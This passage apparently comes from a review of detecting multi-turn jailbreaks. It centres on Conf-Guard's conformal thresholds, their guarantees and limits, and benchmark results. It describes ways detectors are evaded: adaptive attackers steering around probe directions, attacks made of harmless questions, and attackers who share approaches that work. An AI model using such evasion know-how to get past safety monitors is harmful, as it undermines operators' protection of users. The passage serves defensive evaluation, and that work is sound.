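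The results also don't show how DART would do in a long session. Its test conversations were short, and Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. The correction still leaves some drift. On ASEval with Qwen3-8B, the average harmless segment scored 0.91 after it, compared with −12.74 before. This adds up to about 6 over seven segments, and would reach 91 over 100 if it continued at the same rate. The total might level off, because it is only the distance between two hidden states, but an operator would need to test this on sessions of realistic length.

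Wang and colleagues report no tests against attackers who know the direction and choose their wording to avoid moving the hidden state along it. Google's improved probes handled long inputs better and went into use with Gemini, but the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapted to them.

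## Conf-Guard: choosing a threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

When a detector scores every turn, the operator must still choose the score at which to stop the conversation. A threshold meant to give a certain false positive rate can miss it badly, as GradSafe's and DART's did. Even if the false positive rate is right, the operator doesn't know from it how many attacks the threshold will catch.

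*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets the threshold from recorded attacks instead. The operator chooses what share of attacks to stop, such as 95%, and Conf-Guard finds a threshold that achieves this on average, if future attacks come from the same source as the recorded ones. It can use the score of almost any detector.

### From 99 attacks to a threshold

Conf-Guard uses a form of conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents as a way to get rigorous error bounds with no assumptions about the model and minimal assumptions about the data. This statistical technique compares a new case with a *calibration set* of cases whose outcomes are known. Conf-Guard's calibration set consists of attacks, each labeled with the turn in which the model first gave a harmful answer.

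Conf-Guard treats low scores as suspicious and stops the conversation as soon as a turn scores at or below the threshold. Suppose the model gives its first harmful answer in turn four, and the first four turns score 4.6, 2.3, 2.9 and 0.7. A threshold of 1 stops the conversation in turn four, after the model has written the harmful answer but before the user sees it. A threshold of 2.5 stops it in turn two, which is also in time. A threshold of 0.5 is too low, because the lowest threshold that works for this attack is 0.7, the lowest score up to and including turn four.

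An operator with 99 calibration attacks can find this number for each and sort the results from lowest to highest. For a target of 95%, Conf-Guard uses the 95th number as its threshold, which stops at least 95 of the 99 attacks in time.

A new attack also has a lowest threshold that stops it. If the attack comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chosen threshold stops the new attack if it ranks among the first 95, which has a 95% chance. By the same argument, a threshold that stops only 94 of the 99 (94.9%) would guarantee only a 94% chance of stopping a new attack.

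With *n* calibration attacks and a target γ, Conf-Guard uses the lowest threshold that stops at least (*n* + 1) × γ of them in time. The rule works for any *n*, but a small calibration set can make it useless. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold would have to stop at least 15.2 attacks, which is impossible, so Conf-Guard stops every conversation immediately. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration attacks.

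### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem assumes that the calibration attacks and the new attack are exchangeable, and that the operator chose the score independently of them. Under these assumptions, the probability that Conf-Guard stops the new attack before the user sees a harmful answer is at least γ. This guarantee is much stronger than the same guarantee for a random conversation, because if one conversation in a thousand were an attack, a system with no detector would keep 99.9% of conversations free of successful attacks.

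The theorem places no limit on false alarms. Stopping every conversation before the first answer would satisfy it, and Conf-Guard has no penalty for stopping early, unlike TurnGate's training. If a score barely separates attacks from harmless conversations, Conf-Guard still reaches its target, but only by stopping a large share of the harmless ones. The *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless conversations that Conf-Guard stops, therefore reflects the quality of the score.

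The 95% catch rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, as Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conf-Gen*, the more general framework behind Conf-Guard. An operator has only one calibration set. If it contains 99 independent attacks, there is about a 44% chance that the threshold catches less than 95% of future attacks, and about a 2.5% chance that it catches less than 90%. With a larger calibration set, the catch rate is likely to be closer to 95%.

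The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of attack separately. If 95% of the attacks are of one kind and 5% of another, a threshold that stops all of the first and none of the second meets a 95% target. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that ordinary conformal prediction offers no guarantee for subgroups. Catch rates can differ widely between kinds of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, another detector based on hidden states, with a threshold set on real users' prompts. On Llama 2, it caught 94% of the attacks from one automated method and 3% of those that used Zulu.

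Persistent attackers are another problem, because the guarantee applies to each conversation separately. An attacker with an independent 5% chance of success per attempt would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

### Combining a classifier with a measure of unusualness

Zhang and colleagues build their scores from two parts. The first is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability an existing safety classifier assigns to a turn being a jailbreak. This part is 4.6 when *p* is 1% and 0.7 when *p* is 50%.

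The second part measures how unusual the turn is. Conf-Guard uses an embedding model to find the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations. The score is the negative of the average distance to those five turns. Chatbot developers can collect harmless conversations easily, whereas recorded attacks are scarce.

The simplest combination adds the two parts. Suppose two turns each have a 10% probability of being a jailbreak, so the first part is 2.3 for both. If their average distances from their harmless neighbors are 0.4 and 0.9, the second parts are −0.4 and −0.9, and the totals are 1.9 and 1.4. A threshold of 1.5 would stop only the second turn, whose total falls below it.

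Conf-Guard can also give each part its own threshold and either stop when one part raises an alarm or wait until both have. Requiring both alarms makes it easier to miss an attack, so each part needs a higher target catch rate. For an overall target of 95%, each part must reach 97.5%, because two miss rates of 2.5% can add up to 5%.

Most of these scores treat each turn separately. The measure of unusualness ignores earlier turns, and only two of the tested classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron, received the conversation history. Conf-Guard is therefore mostly a stateless detector that checks every turn. The theorem would also hold for a stateful score such as DeepContext's, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

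Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history. At a false refusal rate of 5%, 48% of attacks in one set of simulated conversations succeeded when Llama Guard 3 judged the model's answers one turn at a time, and 73% succeeded when it also received the history. The history made little difference on attacks written by people. The increase in the simulated conversations resembles the dilution that weakened GradSafe on longer text, although they didn't investigate the cause.

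### Simulated attackers and real users

To calibrate and test Conf-Guard, Zhang and colleagues needed attacks with a label for every turn. They had one language model play the attacker and a second respond. The attacker used 13 published multi-turn strategies, including Crescendo, across ten topics such as health and travel. It labeled each of its prompts as benign or malicious, and the responder labeled its own answers. Both models were versions of Gemini in one pair and versions of GPT in the other. Each pair also had a *high-compliance* version, in which they instructed the responder to go along with the attack in the last turn.

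They also used the human-written attacks from MHJ, with newly generated answers, and harmless conversations from WildChat. The table compares Conf-Guard with the best existing classifier when both refuse 5% of harmless conversations. The last column gives the target that corresponds to this setting, which is the share of attacks an operator could guarantee to stop at that price:

| Test conversations | Attacks that succeeded, best classifier alone | Attacks that succeeded, Conf-Guard | Conf-Guard's target |
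|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9.6% | 10.1% | 73.5% |
| Gemini, high compliance | 13.0% | 12.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT | 5.8% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT, high compliance | 3.8% | 3.4% | 97.0% |
| MHJ and WildChat | 31.4% | 19.8% | 57.5% |
| MHJ and WildChat, high compliance | 56.2% | 47.2% | 44.5% |

On the GPT conversations, an operator could set a target catch rate of 95% or more and interrupt only one harmless conversation in 20. With human attackers and real users, the operator could set a target of only about 45% to 58% at the same false refusal rate.

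The 19.8% in the fifth row also looks better than it is, because the model refused many of these attacks by itself. Even when the detector stopped almost nothing, only about 51% succeeded. Conf-Guard counts attacks the model refuses as stopped, so on these conversations it could meet a 45% catch-rate target without interrupting a conversation.

Conf-Guard stops more attacks when it is allowed a higher false refusal rate. In the high-compliance test with MHJ and WildChat, Conf-Guard with the classifier WildGuard let 75% of attacks succeed at a false refusal rate of 1%, and 19% at a rate of 15%. But none of the versions that Zhang and colleagues report for this test reached a 95% catch rate, even when they refused 15% of harmless conversations.

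The simulated harmless conversations, in which a model asked clear, concise questions about a topic, were probably too easy to recognize as harmless. GPT-4.1, which Zhang and colleagues also tested as a detector, flagged none of them but 13% to 14% of the WildChat conversations. GradSafe's false alarms also rose sharply on WildChat. The attacks also differed between the tests, so the harmless conversations may account for only part of the gap.

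Conf-Guard improved only slightly on the best classifier in simulated conversations. In the high-compliance Gemini test, one fewer attack out of 208 succeeded. The gains were larger with MHJ and WildChat, where 17 of 86 attacks succeeded instead of 27. The gains were largest over weak classifiers. In the high-compliance GPT test, the success rate with Llama Guard 3 fell from 28.4% to 9.6%, but Llama Guard contributed nothing to the lower rate because the version of Conf-Guard chosen on validation data used only the measure of unusualness.

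Zhang and colleagues also tested the guarantee itself. They tried targets from 0 to 100% in 78 combinations of test set, classifier and setting, and found no violations beyond what chance could explain. In one high-compliance Gemini test, calibrating on 60 attacks gave results very close to those from calibrating on all 416.

### Deciding before the model answers

Conf-Guard can also decide whether to stop the conversation before the model writes its next answer, which avoids generating an answer that the user will never see. The score can still use earlier answers. In this prompt-only setting, Conf-Guard has to stop the conversation before the model responds to the first malicious prompt, so any response to that prompt, even a refusal, counts as a successful attack.

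At a false refusal rate of 5%, 1.9% to 11.5% of the simulated attacks and 58% to 62% of the MHJ attacks succeeded by this measure. In one of the Gemini tests, Conf-Guard stopped 88.9% of attacks, short of its 92% target. With 208 test attacks, chance could easily produce that shortfall.

The prompt-only guarantee is a poor fit for context-dependent harm because it assumes that someone can identify the first malicious prompt. An attack made up of individually harmless questions may have no such prompt. The simulated attacker had to label its last message malicious whatever it had written.

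The labels are debatable in the other setting as well. Three people checked a tenth of the attacks from three test sets and agreed with 95.5% of the labels. But in one example from the paper, a user discussing sports rivalries asks about unorthodox ways teams or fans have unsettled opponents, and the model mentions fans who set off fireworks outside a hotel at night. The benchmark counts this second turn as a jailbreak, and Conf-Guard stops the conversation there, two to four turns before any other detector reacts. Zhang and colleagues present this as early detection of malicious intent, and the user did go on to ask for much worse. However, a sports fan could ask the same question and get the same answer. If the calibration set contains many labels like this, Conf-Guard has to use a higher threshold and will interrupt more harmless conversations.

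### Must new attacks resemble the old ones?

The ranking argument works only if the new attack is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. This holds if the attacks are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them, with the new one included, leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed source are always exchangeable.

Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it may seem. It applies to whole conversations, so the turns within a conversation can depend on one another in any way. If a developer picks attackers at random from a fixed pool, the resulting conversations are exchangeable even when each attacker tries their best to jailbreak the model and changes tactics whenever something fails. A developer could come close to this by hiring randomly selected teams of professional testers.

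This addresses attackers who adapt during a conversation, but not those who learn from one conversation to the next. The people who attack a public chatbot aren't a random sample from the developer's pool of testers, and they can see which conversations get cut off. Once they find an approach that works, they will use it more often and share it. The attacks then no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so the theorem no longer applies.

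The loss can be moderate. If a fifth of all attacks were of a new kind and Conf-Guard stopped half of those, a catch rate of 95% would fall to 86%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss is limited by how far the data depart from exchangeability. But an operator can't measure that departure for attacks nobody has invented yet.

Zhang and colleagues calibrated the threshold on ten of their 13 attack strategies and tested it on the other three, including Crescendo. The catch rate still met the target in most cases but fell short in some, such as when the score used Meta's Prompt Guard 2. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild because the same model wrote both sets of attacks. A person with a new idea might write attacks that differ much more from the calibration set.

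*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that attacks change. The study trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of attacks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining a detector every week on its own verdicts kept the miss rate at 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The study covered only single prompts, and the attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

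An operator could also recalibrate Conf-Guard regularly, but would need newly labeled attacks. If the operator used the detector's own verdicts as labels, the calibration set would omit the attacks the detector missed, and the catch rate would look too high.

### Noticing that the attacks have changed

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) uses conformal methods to detect when a new kind of attack has appeared. Its monitor, Persist-3, calculates how unusual each incoming attack prompt would be for every known attack method. It averages the results over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if, three times in a row, the prompts fit even the closest known method poorly.

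In streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to an unfamiliar method halfway through, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Conf-Guard might still stop some of those because of the resemblance, but an operator can't count on that because its score measures something different. The monitor also needs a stream containing only attacks, which an operator would first have to separate from ordinary traffic.

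Another option is to keep the old calibration attacks but give more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Zhang and colleagues leave such corrections to future work. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this reweighting with four safety classifiers, and for three of them it failed without any visible error. The program that estimated the weights could distinguish old from new text perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight, which had the same effect as not reweighting. Compressing the text representations to 32 numbers restored much of the lost coverage for two classifiers, but Leong measured this for only one type of change.
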